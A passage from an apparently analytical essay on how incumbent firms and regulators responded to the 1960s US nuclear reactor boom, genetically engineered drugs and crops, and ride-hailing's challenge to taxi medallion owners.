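Westinghouse matched General Electric's terms, and between December 1962 and mid-1966 suppliers signed turnkey contracts for 13 plants. General Electric stopped offering them in June 1966, and Westinghouse in effect did the same. By then utilities were willing to order reactors without a fixed price. The most surprising order came from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer in the middle of a coalfield, which chose two 1,065-megawatt reactors.

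| Year | Reactors ordered | Nuclear capacity in service at year's end (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 4 | 780 |
| 1964 | 0 | 830 |
| 1965 | 7 | 902 |
| 1966 | 21 | 992 |
| 1967 | 31 | 1,004 |
| 1968 | 16 | 2,007 |

These are Montgomery and Quirk's figures; Walker counts 20 orders for 1966. The Tennessee Valley Authority's order alone was for twice as much nuclear capacity as the country had in service at the time.

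The turnkey plants cost their builders nearly twice what the utilities paid. Montgomery and Quirk put the combined loss at about $1.1 billion, $608 million of it General Electric's, but they call such figures educated guesses at best. Cost estimates also rose for utilities that ordered without a fixed price. In January 1967 they expected the non-turnkey plants ordered in 1966 to cost an average of $122 per kilowatt. By January 1973 the average estimate for those still under construction was $277.

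### Loss leader or demonstration?

A common explanation for the boom is that the turnkey plants were loss leaders. General Electric thought it could break even if it built three plants like Oyster Creek, because it would learn from each how to build the next more cheaply. Westinghouse had to match the price. When costs rose, both companies stopped offering turnkey plants, but utilities had come to expect reactors to cost about $130 per kilowatt and kept ordering them.

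Montgomery and Quirk question this account because most of the causes Westinghouse gave for its overruns, such as labour costs that rose by 30% a year from 1967, appeared only after the turnkey offers had ended. They see no evidence that the suppliers knew more about future costs than the utilities did.

They suggest instead that the turnkey plants were demonstration projects, which the suppliers paid for because they would earn the most if large reactors proved practical. Once utilities believed that the technology worked, they had their own reasons to buy it. A reactor protected them against higher coal prices and produced no smoke at a time when air pollution was becoming a political issue. Regulation also encouraged them, because a regulated utility may earn a set return on the capital it invests. At 7%, a $150 million plant allows a profit of $10.5 million a year, and a $110 million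 plant only $7.7 million. If costs rose, the utility could usually pass them on to its customers.

In both accounts, suppliers sold at a loss to create a market. One General Electric official said that it would take a long time to restore to the treasury what the company had spent "to establish ourselves in the nuclear business". The accounts disagree mainly over whether utilities fooled themselves about the price. The demonstration theory explains why utilities might sensibly have paid more for nuclear power than for coal, but the turnkey plants were far from a complete demonstration when utilities ordered 52 reactors in 1966 and 1967. Connecticut Yankee and San Onofre did not enter commercial service until 1968, and Oyster Creek followed in 1969, so utilities had seen only that construction was going reasonably well.

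General Electric's bid put pressure on Westinghouse, which made a similar offer and then withdrew it after General Electric did. The utilities followed each other's example in buying reactors, and Sporn called the result a "great bandwagon market". Their rush was less clearly a race, because most of them had their own territory, and a utility in Illinois lost no customers when one in New Jersey bought a reactor.

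### What the government contributed

The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power, but it gave regulation much less attention. Seaborg estimated in 1967 that the commissioners spent about a sixth of their time on regulation. The regulatory staff grew from 339 in 1964 to 540 in 1971, out of roughly 7,000 AEC employees. Other divisions recognised that safety mattered but worried that zealous regulators might hinder their own programmes. According to Walker, these divisions didn't interfere directly in licensing decisions, but their views still influenced the regulators.

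Congress also protected the industry from the cost of a disaster. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 arranged $560 million of insurance for a nuclear accident, most of it from the government, and capped the industry's liability at that amount. A study for the AEC that year estimated that the worst conceivable accident could cause $7 billion of property damage. Without the act, few companies would have risked building a reactor. But limiting what they could lose in court also gave them less reason to be careful.

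The Navy strongly influenced the choice of reactor. In the late 1940s Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran its nuclear submarine programme, settled on light water, and the first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1954 with a Westinghouse reactor. The AEC then chose Westinghouse, again under Rickover, to design the first large civilian plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that this early lead locked the industry into light water, because engineers learned from each plant and made the next one cheaper and less risky. Other designs therefore fell further behind, whether or not they would have been better in the long run.

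Nobody can say for certain that other reactor designs would have been better than the water-cooled design that civilian plants inherited from submarines. American utilities ordered one high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in 1965, for Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, and it ran poorly. But a submarine needs a small reactor that produces a lot of power, and a compact core heats up quickly if it loses its water. This became the main safety problem of the large civilian plants.

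### Larger reactors and unfinished tests

Suppliers made their reactors bigger to compete with coal. In the mid-1960s they had operating experience only with plants of about 200 megawatts or less, but they were selling plants of 500, then 800, then over 1,000 megawatts. Between when the Oyster Creek nuclear plant was ordered and when it began commercial operation, the Atomic Energy Commission issued construction permits for 38 larger plants. Suppliers had scaled up coal plants in the same way since the early 1950s, apparently with success, but by the late 1960s the giant coal plants were proving less reliable than their owners had hoped.

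Size mattered for safety because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. Control rods stop the splitting of atoms, but radioactive material in the core still gives off heat at up to about 7% of the previous rate. A plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat, so its core still gives off about 200 megawatts just after shutdown. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the core can melt unless an emergency system floods or sprays it. Experts were confident that in small plants the containment building, a shell of steel or concrete around the reactor, would hold in the radioactive material even if the core melted. They weren't confident of this for large plants, partly because suppliers hadn't enlarged the building in proportion to the reactor.

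The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that reviewed every application, raised this problem in the summer of 1966 while considering new reactors at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point near New York City. It approved both after the suppliers agreed to improve the emergency cooling, but it drafted a strongly worded letter asking for vigorous research and for designs that could survive a melted core. In September, the AEC commissioners asked the committee to hold the letter back because they feared the public would misunderstand it, and Seaborg worried about the effect on the industry. The committee agreed, over some members' protests, after Seaborg proposed a special task force.

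Six of the task force's twelve members came from industry, and its chairman, William Ergen, warned that its report might be too optimistic. In the report, published in October 1967, the task force openly acknowledged that a melted core might breach the containment building, but concluded that the existing emergency systems were good enough to prevent the core from melting. The experiments behind that conclusion were small laboratory tests.

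The AEC was planning a much more realistic test, in which it would cut off the cooling water to a specially built reactor in Idaho. It hoped to have the reactor ready by 1965, but by that summer it didn't expect to run the main test before April 1969. One of its advisory panels complained that the results wouldn't help with decisions about where to put reactors until the early 1970s. The first such test with a nuclear core took place in December 1978, when dozens of large plants were already running. In small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water had flowed out through the break without reaching the simulated core. The apparatus was too unlike a real reactor to prove that the real systems would fail, but the results cast doubt on the calculations the AEC was relying on.

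The boom also overloaded the staff who reviewed the plants. Peter Morris, who headed reactor licensing, complained about the workload in November 1966, before the busiest year for orders. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 12 months for applications made in 1966 to 38 months for those made in 1970. Montgomery and Quirk attribute much of the early delay to bottlenecks among the AEC's staff and advisers. Environmental and competition reviews later added to the delay.

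Permits became much slower to get and some of the checks became stricter, so competition did not simply weaken the checks. When the advisory committee warned in 1965 that the steel vessel around a large core might rupture, one manufacturer replied that the possibility was zero. The AEC issued detailed new guidelines anyway, and by 1968 the committee was satisfied that vessels were much better made and inspected. Owners of plants under construction also agreed to upgrade their emergency cooling.

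Judged by the checks that were available and expected at the time, emergency cooling is a borderline case. The AEC's own advisers thought the full test was important, and the AEC licensed large plants without it. But the equipment for the test didn't exist yet, and engineers honestly believed the plants were safe. The commercial pressure is easier to establish. Suppliers enlarged their reactors to compete with coal, which made it less certain that the containment would hold, and the surge in orders made the AEC anxious to avoid delays. A good part of that pressure came from the price of coal, in addition to the competition between General Electric and Westinghouse.

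### What harm followed

The best-known accident of the boom years happened in a different kind of reactor, the Michigan breeder. In October 1966, pieces of metal that the designers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and two of the 103 fuel assemblies partly melted. The accident posed no serious threat to the public. The plant at West Valley, New York, where a company reprocessed used fuel from 1966 to 1972, exposed workers to excessive radiation and released radioactive material into nearby streams.

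The closest thing to the accident that the advisory committee had feared happened in March 1979 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a large light-water reactor that had received its construction permit in 1969. Cooling water escaped through a valve that was stuck open. The emergency system started, but the operators misread the situation and cut it back. About half the core melted, but the containment building held. Studies of people living nearby have found little or no effect on their health. The reactor's owners were left with a ruined plant three months after it entered commercial service.

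The financial damage was much larger and easier to trace to the boom. Suppliers lost money on the turnkey plants, and utilities and their customers paid for the overruns on many of the others. By 1976 a new nuclear plant cost about $560 per kilowatt. Montgomery and Quirk attribute most of the increase after 1970 to licensing changes that objectors had brought about, including environmental reviews and stricter safety standards. Some of this increase was probably the cost of settling safety questions after construction had begun, when changes are most expensive. In 1975 and 1976 utilities ordered seven reactors and cancelled sixteen.

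## How did drug, chemical and seed companies respond to genetic engineering?

Genetic engineering means changing an organism's DNA directly, often by adding a gene from another species. It threatened drug companies' methods of finding new drugs and some of pesticide makers' sales, but few of these companies tried to stop it. Drug companies formed alliances with the start-ups that had the technology. Monsanto, an American chemical company, became the leading seller of genetically modified (GM) crops. The strongest opposition came from the European public. Economists and political scientists disagree about whether European pesticide makers also contributed to it.

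### The scientists' own rules

The scientists developing genetic engineering were the first to restrict it. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to put off certain experiments, including some that would make bacteria resistant to more antibiotics. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk, but not to do the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, issued similar guidelines in June 1976.

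The pause was easier to arrange because no company had a product to delay at the time. The guidelines were binding only on federally funded laboratories, but companies followed them voluntarily.

Competition soon put even academics under pressure to break the rules. In early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was trying to be the first to copy the rat insulin gene, and it used a carrier for the gene that the NIH had not yet certified. The team later said it had destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

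### Why drug companies formed alliances

Eli Lilly sold most of the insulin that American diabetics used, and extracted it from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. In August 1978 Genentech, a two-year-old start-up in California, and its partners at the City of Hope medical centre got bacteria to make human insulin. Within days, Lilly signed an agreement with Genentech to pay for development, make and sell the product, and pay Genentech royalties. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the insulin in October 1982, its first approval of a genetically engineered drug.

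The new insulin would displace Lilly's own, so the replacement effect gave Lilly a reason to hold back. But Genentech could have taken it to another company, so Lilly, like Gilbert and Newbery's monopolist, couldn't count on keeping its old profit. Lilly also worried about running short of pancreases. Genentech had no large factory or sales force and had never taken a drug through approval.

Many other drug companies made similar agreements. Rothaermel (2001), in *Incumbent's Advantage Through Exploiting Complementary Assets via Interfirm Cooperation*, studied 889 alliances between 32 large drug companies and suppliers of biotechnology, from the mid-1970s to 1997. More than 1,100 new companies entered the industry in that period, bringing science that the drug companies mostly lacked. In interviews for the study, people in the industry estimated that a chemist who moved to biotechnology lost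 80% to 100% of the value of their skills. The drug companies' complementary assets kept their value. They knew how to run clinical trials and deal with the FDA, the largest had sales forces of around 10,000 people, and they could afford to develop a drug, which took over ten years and up to $500 million.

Rothaermel sorted the alliances by purpose. In 317 of them, the drug company worked on discovery, development or manufacturing, often to learn the technology. In 589, it ran trials, handled approval or sold the product, using assets it already had (17 alliances did both). Companies with more alliances had brought more biotechnology products to market, up to a limit of roughly 55 alliances based on the study's coefficients, about twice the average. Alliances that used existing assets were more strongly linked to new products than those aimed at learning, and companies with more new products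 earned higher returns in 1998 and 1999.

The sample is small, and causation could run the other way, because a successful drug company attracts more partners. It is also unsurprising that alliances to sell nearly finished drugs produced more drugs. Rothaermel also reports that, in the market as a whole, established companies were selling seven of the ten best-selling biotechnology drugs by the late 1990s, none of which they had developed. They kept a large share of the money too. American Home Products, for example, received about 45% of the gross profits on Enbrel, an arthritis drug from the start-up Immunex, for helping to sell it.

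Some scholars see these alliances as co-opting the start-ups, because the alliances may have kept them from displacing the established companies. Rothaermel leaves the question open and points out that an alliance with a well-known company also raised a start-up's stock market value. For patients, it probably mattered more that every seller had to pass the same tests, so no competitor could get ahead by skipping trials. The FDA approved Lilly's new insulin unusually fast, about five months after the company applied, but Lilly had first tested it in people, starting in 1980.

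### Why Monsanto bet on crops

Pesticide makers had a more pressing reason to want something new. By the mid-1980s, according to IRGC (2018), a Swiss-based council on risk governance, many effective pesticides were cheap because their patents had expired, and companies were finding it increasingly hard to invent better ones. Most of the large pesticide makers saw GM crops as a solution to these problems.

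Monsanto's herbicide Roundup was an especially good product to combine with genetically engineered crops. Roundup kills almost any plant, so farmers could not spray it over a growing crop. In 1996 Monsanto launched a soybean that tolerated Roundup, which let farmers spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. The soybean increased sales of Roundup and gave farmers a reason to stay with Monsanto after its American patent on the herbicide ran out in 2000. Insect-resistant crops, in contrast, reduced the need for insecticide. They contain a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that makes the plant poisonous to certain pests. Monsanto had little to lose from selling these crops because its main farm chemicals were herbicides.

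Monsanto's genes were worth little without good seed to put them in, and other companies owned that seed. In 1992 Monsanto let Pioneer Hi-Bred, the largest American seed company, use its soybean gene for a single payment of $500,000, which soon looked very cheap. Between 1996 and 1998 Monsanto bought several seed companies, including Asgrow, Holden's and DeKalb. DuPont, a chemical company with crop biotechnology of its own, bought a fifth of Pioneer in 1997 and the rest in 1999. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, Monsanto passed DuPont in the world seed market when it bought Seminis, a vegetable-seed company, in 2005. The incumbents appear to have been racing to own seed companies, and a company can overpay in such a race without putting anyone at risk.

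### Why Monsanto asked for rules

According to a 2001 New York Times investigation, four Monsanto executives visited Vice President George H. W. Bush in late 1986 to ask for federal regulation of genetically engineered products, though the company had none to sell yet. That June, the government had published a framework that divided regulation among the FDA, the Department of Agriculture and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The executives expected people to distrust food that no government had checked. They also had reason to fear lawsuits, because one had delayed a field trial of engineered bacteria in California since 1984.

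A company may also want rules because they keep competitors out, and people have suspected AI companies of this when they asked for regulation. The agricultural economists Graff, Hochman and colleagues (2015) make this argument about GM crops. Governments could have treated a GM crop as a new variety of seed, which usually needs little approval. Most instead chose rules like those for pesticides, requiring expensive tests that large companies can afford but small seed companies often can't. The rules apply because of how a breeder made the plant, so a crop that tolerates a herbicide because of an ordinary mutation can go on sale without the tests.

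In India, the government approval process for Bt cotton worked much like a patent. Monsanto and its Indian partner Mahyco had no patent there on the gene they used, but from 2002 until 2006 they had the only approved Bt cotton. A competitor could legally breed the gene into its own cotton, but then had to get that variety approved. This meant either repeating safety tests at a cost of millions of rupees or paying Monsanto and Mahyco for their data, and nearly all competitors paid for the data. Unapproved Bt seed also circulated widely, because officials couldn't realistically inspect every cotton field.

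India shows that strict rules can reward the first company to comply, but it is weak evidence about Monsanto's motives sixteen years earlier. Monsanto also did not consistently want strict rules. According to the New York Times, it later dropped its cautious approach, and in 1992 the FDA announced a policy under which most GM foods needed no approval before sale and companies consulted the agency voluntarily. If Monsanto had mainly wanted a barrier to entrants, we would expect it to have objected to this policy.

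### Did European pesticide makers want the restrictions?

In the late 1990s, the European Union (EU) became much stricter on GM crops than the United States. Graff, Hochman and David Zilberman argued in 2009 that the economic interests of established companies and farmers help explain why. Around 2000, spending on farm chemicals fell by about 10%, and farmers spent more on GM seed that did the same job. *The Political Economy of Biotechnology* (Zilberman, Graff and colleagues, 2015) points out that the chemical suppliers who lost these sales were largely European, while most producers of GM crops were American. European pesticide makers therefore had less to gain from GM crops and less reason to resist restrictions. Restrictions would also protect European farmers from cheap imports. Consumers might gain from lower food prices, but hardly enough to make them lobby for GM crops. Graff and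 colleagues put the gain from Bt maize at less than $2 a year for each American.

Stephan replies in *Revisiting the Transatlantic Divergence over GMOs* (2012) that there is little evidence that European companies or the main farming organisations encouraged strict rules. Companies such as Syngenta in Switzerland and Bayer in Germany competed with the Americans worldwide, and some closed or moved research laboratories as the European market shrank. Other evidence supports him. A study that Graff himself co-wrote, summarised in SeedQuest's *New study on agricultural biotechnology industry finds rapid maturation and consolidation*, found that research on GM crops was shifting in 2002 towards large companies, including Syngenta, Bayer and BASF. *Innovation Challenges for the European Agbiotech Industry* (2001) describes pesticide makers as the main force bringing pesticides, biotechnology and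 seeds together.

Corporate Watch, a group that campaigns against large companies, reports that notifications of GM field trials in the EU fell by 76% between 1998 and 2001. In a survey it cites, 39% of respondents had cancelled at least one GM research programme in the previous four years, and they mainly blamed the unclear legal situation and low public acceptance. A company that welcomed the restrictions is unlikely to have started so much research that it then had to cancel. Stephan accepts part of the economists' case, because neither the large companies nor European farmers needed GM crops to survive in the short term. That might explain why the companies defended the technology half-heartedly, but it doesn't show that they supported a ban.

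Public distrust explains more, but sources disagree about how early it set in. Graff and colleagues cite a 1999 analysis in which European and American attitudes started out much the same, and suggest that interest groups may have helped to shape opinion afterwards. Stephan cites earlier surveys in which a large majority of Europeans already thought the technology harmful and 85% wanted stricter rules. The surveys asked different questions, so they can't settle what Europeans thought at the start. Europeans were clearly hostile later, as only 27% took a positive view of GM food by 2005 and only 23% by 2010.

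Food scares contributed to European opposition to GM crops. In March 1996, after years of reassuring the public, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. The first American GM soybeans reached Europe that autumn. *Why Does Biotech Regulation Differ So Much Between The US And EU?* notes that this scare and others are a standard justification for EU policy. Stephan thinks they sped up a change that was already under way, because many Europeans had felt since the 1980s that something was wrong with modern farming.

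Supermarkets probably did more than any other incumbents to keep GM food out of Europe, and they acted to keep customers who distrusted it. A few large chains sold much of Europe's food, and each was vulnerable to a boycott. The chains had no stake in GM crops, so campaigners could put pressure on them and leave the seed companies without buyers. The American food trade was more dispersed and kept buying GM crops.

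Protecting farmers from foreign competition is a less convincing motive for Europe's restrictions on GM crops. The restrictions did hurt American exporters, who claimed to lose $300 million a year, according to a 2006 news report on the campaign site GMWatch. But few of Europe's main farming organisations opposed GM crops at first, and most farmers turned against them only after consumers did. In France, the government and mainstream farmers initially saw biotechnology as a competitive advantage. The EU itself had promoted the technology as a symbol of European progress since the 1980s (Levidow, 2009, *Making Europe Unsafe for Agbiotech*).

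### The freeze, the trade ruling and the new law

From October 1998 to May 2004 the EU approved no new GM crops, although no law required it. National governments have a formal role in EU approvals, and in June 1999 five of them said they would block new approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Some also banned crops that the EU had already approved. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003.

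In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that the EU's freeze on approving GM crops had caused undue delay, and that national bans by member states lacked a proper risk assessment. It didn't decide whether GM crops were safe. The EU had already resumed approvals under stricter rules, so the ruling changed little on European farms. By 2012, according to Stephan, the EU had approved only two GM varieties for growing, an insect-resistant maize from Monsanto and an industrial potato from BASF. That January BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina because too few Europeans accepted the technology.

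Gene editing has since reopened the matter. It changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen place, and the result can be identical to a natural mutation. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that gene-edited plants were subject to the existing GM rules. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a law that relaxes those rules for some plants, after national governments had approved it in the Council. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* describes two categories:

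- **NGT-1** plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once the authorities have verified this, the law treats them like conventional plants, although seed bags must carry a label.
- **NGT-2** plants have larger or more complex changes. They still need a risk assessment, EU authorisation and labels, and national governments may forbid farmers to grow them.

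Most of the law will apply only after two years, probably from mid-2028, according to Calea Europeană's *Noi tehnici genomice*. Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides can't qualify as NGT-1, so the two traits on which companies like Monsanto built the GM business stay under the strict rules. For other traits, the law comes close to the seed-style regulation that Graff and colleagues prefer. It should help smaller breeders, though they may still have to deal with large companies' patents. Proposals to restrict patents on these plants failed, but developers must disclose the relevant patents they know of (Shaw, *European Parliament Approves NGT Regulation*, 2026). ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that thirty European farming and food organisations welcomed the law.

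### StarLink: maize approved for animals but not people

The clearest failure of care in the early GM business involved StarLink, a Bt maize from the German pesticide maker AgrEvo, which soon became part of Aventis CropScience. In May 1998 the US EPA approved StarLink for animal feed and industrial uses such as fuel, but not for human food. StarLink's insecticidal protein, Cry9C, broke down more slowly in digestion and under heat than the proteins in other Bt maize. Many food allergens also resist digestion and heat, so the EPA wanted more evidence before it let people eat the maize.

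The company then had to keep StarLink apart from other maize by making sure that farmers planted it at a distance and sold the harvest only for permitted uses, but many farmers later said that nobody had told them about these requirements. Separation was also difficult because elevators (the depots that buy and store farmers' grain) normally pour many farms' maize into the same bins, and because pollen blew into neighbouring fields. In 2000 farmers grew about 350,000 acres of StarLink, less than 0.5% of the American maize crop.

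In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups announced that a laboratory had found StarLink DNA in taco shells sold by Kraft. Food companies eventually recalled about 300 products. In October Aventis gave up its approval for StarLink and, with the Department of Agriculture, arranged to buy back the harvest. Aventis and other companies later agreed to pay farmers about $110 million. The economists Colin Carter and Aaron Smith estimated in 2007 that the episode had lowered American maize prices by almost 7% for at least a year, so farmers who had never planted StarLink also lost money. Government scientists tested people who reported allergic reactions and found no sign that StarLink had caused them, although advisers to the EPA warned that the test could not rule it out. The episode started a debate about regulation, but Stephan notes that the American public soon lost interest.

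Deploying StarLink was unsafe even if nobody fell ill, because AgrEvo knew the maize might cause allergies and it was not kept separate from human food as planned. The evidence that competition caused this is weaker. Competitors were already selling Bt maize approved for food, so AgrEvo was late and would have lost customers each season it waited for a decision on food approval. That fits the idea that the company that falls behind in a race takes the risks. But AgrEvo could also have sold StarLink early simply to start recovering its research costs, and poor supervision of farmers would have let the maize into human food even without competitors. The EPA made the early sale possible by approving for animal feed a crop that nobody could reliably keep out of human food. In 2001 it said it would stop granting such split approvals.

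## How did taxi owners, cities and carmakers respond to ride-hailing?

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft let people order a ride through a phone app, often from somebody driving their own car without a taxi licence. Taxi owners fought them much harder than drug or seed companies fought genetic engineering, because many taxi owners' main asset was a licence that the new companies did without. Most American cities gave in and allowed ride-hailing, while German courts sided with the taxi owners. Carmakers invested in ride-hailing and then in self-driving taxis, and two serious crashes followed.

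### What taxi owners had to lose

A medallion is a permit to run a taxi, named after the metal plate on the bonnet. New York capped medallions at 13,595 in 1937, when its aldermen blamed an excess of taxis for low earnings and crowded streets. Some owners let their permits lapse, and from the 1940s until 1996 there were only about 11,800. Owners could sell their medallions, and the cap made them valuable. The Taxi Medallion Task Force (2020), a panel set up under a city law, says the cap created "a virtual monopoly on taxi services".

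In practice the monopoly covered only passengers who hailed a taxi in the street. By 1987 the city had made medallion taxis remove their dispatch radios, which left booked trips to other firms. This mattered little while passengers had to phone for a car and wait. Once an app could bring a car within minutes, a booked trip was nearly as quick as a hailed one, and Uber could offer it without owning any medallions.

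The average price of a New York taxi medallion peaked at $1.32 million in 2014 and fell to $79,106 in May 2021, during the pandemic, according to city sales data in Chauffeur Driven's *Rising Medallions Could Be Good News for All NYC Transportation*. Most of the fall had happened by 2016, when the price was about $250,000 (Thelen 2018, *Regulating Uber*). Prices have recovered only slightly, to $115,000 in October 2025 (AutoMarketplace 2025, *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%*).

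Medallions lost a much larger share of their value than taxis lost in fares. The Taxi Medallion Task Force puts average fares at $225 per taxi per day in September 2019, 52% less than six years earlier, which implies that they had been about $470. If running the car and paying the driver cost $200 a day throughout, the amount left for the medallion's owner would have fallen from $270 to $25, or by 91%.

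Uber was only one cause. Lenders had let owners borrow far more than many of them could repay. The city also had a reason to encourage high prices, since it made $855 million from medallion sales between 2002 and 2014. A pamphlet for a 2014 auction showed a graph of past prices under the heading "It's Better than the Stock Market", according to infonews.ca's *Panel says ‘mission-driven’ investors should help cabbies*. When the New York Times reported a 17% fall in medallion prices that year, the city's taxi regulator called the findings "speculative" and "misleading", according to WNYC's *Taxi Medallion Prices Drop 17%* (2014).

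Medallion owners were in a worse position than the banks Birkinshaw studied, whose licences kept their value when the banks went online. A taxi owner could adopt an app too, but a medallion was valuable only because people without one couldn't carry the same passengers, and an app couldn't restore that exclusivity. Owners who had borrowed to buy a medallion had a strong reason to oppose Uber, even if they thought its service was better.

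### Launching first and changing the law afterwards

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) defines the term as running a business that needs to change the law and makes this a significant part of its plan. Such a company starts in a legal grey area, tries to become "too big to ban" before regulators respond, and then gets its users to pressure politicians. Uber usually entered a city with licensed limousines and soon added a cheap service that used ordinary drivers.

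Lyft and a smaller company, Sidecar, started using ordinary drivers in San Francisco in 2012, while Uber still relied on licensed ones. In April 2013 Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, wrote in a policy paper that these rivals had gained an advantage and that Uber would follow them wherever regulators were letting them operate. This is unusually direct evidence that competition led a company to drop a safeguard, though the competition came from other entrants rather than from taxi companies. That September, California's regulator legalised the use of ordinary drivers under a new category of licence, with its own rules on insurance and background checks.

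In 2015 Bill de Blasio, the mayor of New York, proposed to limit the number of Uber cars. Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed 25-minute waits and had a button for sending the city a complaint. The mayor shelved the plan within days, and New York didn't pass a cap until August 2018. In Austin, Texas, voters decided in May 2016 to keep a rule requiring fingerprint checks for drivers. Uber and Lyft left, the state legislature overrode the city a year later, and both companies came back.

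Uber disliked such checks largely because they slowed recruitment. According to *Labor Platforms and Gig Work* (2017), by Collier, Dubal and Carter, nearly half of Uber's drivers stopped driving for it within a year, so it constantly needed new ones. Uber also resisted giving drivers the rights of employees, which would have raised its costs. Alaska's workers' compensation board fined Uber $71,000 for treating drivers as independent contractors, and Uber left the state. Two years later the legislature exempted Uber from the law, and the company returned.

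*Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) defends this kind of conduct as a possible source of democratic feedback. The idea has some appeal, because people can judge a service better once they have tried it. However, Uber decided what its users saw and which message they could send. It also claimed to speak for its drivers, although many of them were protesting its fare cuts.

### Why taxi owners won in Germany and lost in America

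Thelen compares the United States, Germany and Sweden. American and German cities both limited the number of taxis before Uber arrived, so the strictness of the old rules can't explain why the results differed between the two countries. Party politics also explains little, because the main parties in each country largely agreed about Uber.

In Germany, national taxi associations went to court almost immediately. Uber launched its cheap service, UberPop, in Berlin in April 2014 and in Hamburg that July, where it received an injunction within days. A court issued a nationwide injunction in September, and by March 2015 a ruling in Frankfurt had effectively banned UberPop across the country. Few people would have missed it, because Uber never recruited enough drivers to make waits short and fares low. The taxi companies also had allies in the public transport authorities and presented themselves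 as defending an orderly service against a company that ignored the law.

American taxi companies were well connected too, but they had to fight city by city, often in front of elected politicians. Uber could start in the places that welcomed it and cite them as examples elsewhere. By the time a city council debated new rules, Uber already had thousands of local users. In a 2019 lecture reported by STIAS, a South African research institute, Thelen said that "no politician wants to be the one to take away consumer accessibility".

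Sweden had removed its limits on taxi numbers in 1990, so officials treated Uber as one more taxi company. The dispute was about tax. Uber paid its drivers from the Netherlands, where the Swedish tax agency couldn't see the payments, and undercover checks caught drivers who hadn't declared their income. Taxi companies, unions and tax officials objected. UberPop, which used unlicensed drivers, closed in 2016, but Uber's service with licensed drivers continued. A government commission proposed new equipment to report fares to the tax authorities.

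The Swedish case suggests that the old rules mattered more than Thelen's comparison of Germany and the United States implies, and *The politics of Uber* (Valdez, 2023) gives them more weight. Still, taxi owners did best where they acted together before Uber had many users and got the courts to decide. The size of their potential losses did not predict the result well, since New York's medallion owners had more to lose than almost anyone and lost anyway. Frieden and Silve's model of ruling elites leaves out voters, who were decisive in American cities.

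*Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier et al., 2018) argues that "deregulation" is the wrong word for what happened in America. In its account, Uber first disregarded the taxi rules, and legislators then wrote easier rules for Uber while keeping the old ones for taxis. The paper calls this "challenger capture", because Uber had more influence over the new rules than the taxi industry did.

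The German victory was partial, because Uber has since returned to many German cities by working with licensed hire-car companies, which the taxi trade also opposes.

### Taxis join the apps

By 2018, Uber's app in Berlin called ordinary taxis for its users. In New York, the Task Force recommended in 2020 that taxis get better apps, possibly shared with other hire cars. In March 2022, Uber agreed with the two companies that supplied most of the city's taxi software to list yellow taxis in its own app. Uber was short of drivers after the pandemic, and taxi drivers needed more passengers.

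Uber ended up listing taxis in both Berlin and New York, but for opposite reasons. Berlin's taxi companies had left Uber with little else to offer, whereas New York's joined because the app already had most of the customers. The listings gave drivers more work but did not restore the value of a medallion. Indebted owners got more help from a November 2021 deal, reached after a hunger strike, in which New York agreed to guarantee loans that the largest lender had reduced.

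### What ride-hailing did to service, earnings and road deaths

Competition probably made taxis better. In a 2015 paper, the economist Scott Wallsten compared taxi complaints in New York and Chicago with Uber's popularity, measured by Google searches. He found that complaints per trip in New York fell as Uber grew, after allowing for the weather and existing trends. In Chicago, people complained less about broken card machines, poor heating and rude drivers. But dissatisfied passengers may have switched to Uber, which would reduce complaints even if taxis hadn't improved.

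Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey studied taxi drivers' earnings in *Drivers of Disruption?* (2018). Because Uber reached American cities at different times, the researchers could compare changes in the cities it had entered with changes in those it hadn't. Drivers' earnings fell by about 10% in cities with Uber relative to cities without it, and there was little sign that drivers worked less. This is a serious loss for a driver on a low income, but medallion prices fell far more, which helps to explain why medallion investors were so determined to stop Uber.

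Researchers disagree about whether ride-hailing increases traffic deaths. *The Cost of Convenience* (2023), by John Barrios, Yael Hochberg and Hanyi Yi, used a similar comparison and found that deaths rose by about 3% after ride-hailing arrived. It also found more driving and congestion, which would explain the increase. Ride-hailing adds traffic because drivers cover many miles without a passenger and some riders would otherwise have taken a bus. An earlier study of the 100 largest American metropolitan areas, by Noli Brazil and David Kirk, found no effect on deaths.

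Michael Anderson and Lucas Davis found the opposite in 2021. They estimated that ride-hailing had reduced traffic deaths by 4%, and alcohol-related ones by 6.1%. They used Uber's records of how many trips began in each neighbourhood, and showed that the date Uber entered a city is a poor measure of how much people used it. This is a good reason to prefer their estimate, and the reduction was concentrated at night and at weekends, when people drink. However, other researchers can't easily check Uber's data, and people may use Uber more in places where roads are becoming safer for other reasons. It is still unclear whether ride-hailing has increased or reduced traffic deaths, and American cities had allowed it long before anyone could tell.

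### Carmakers and the race to remove the driver

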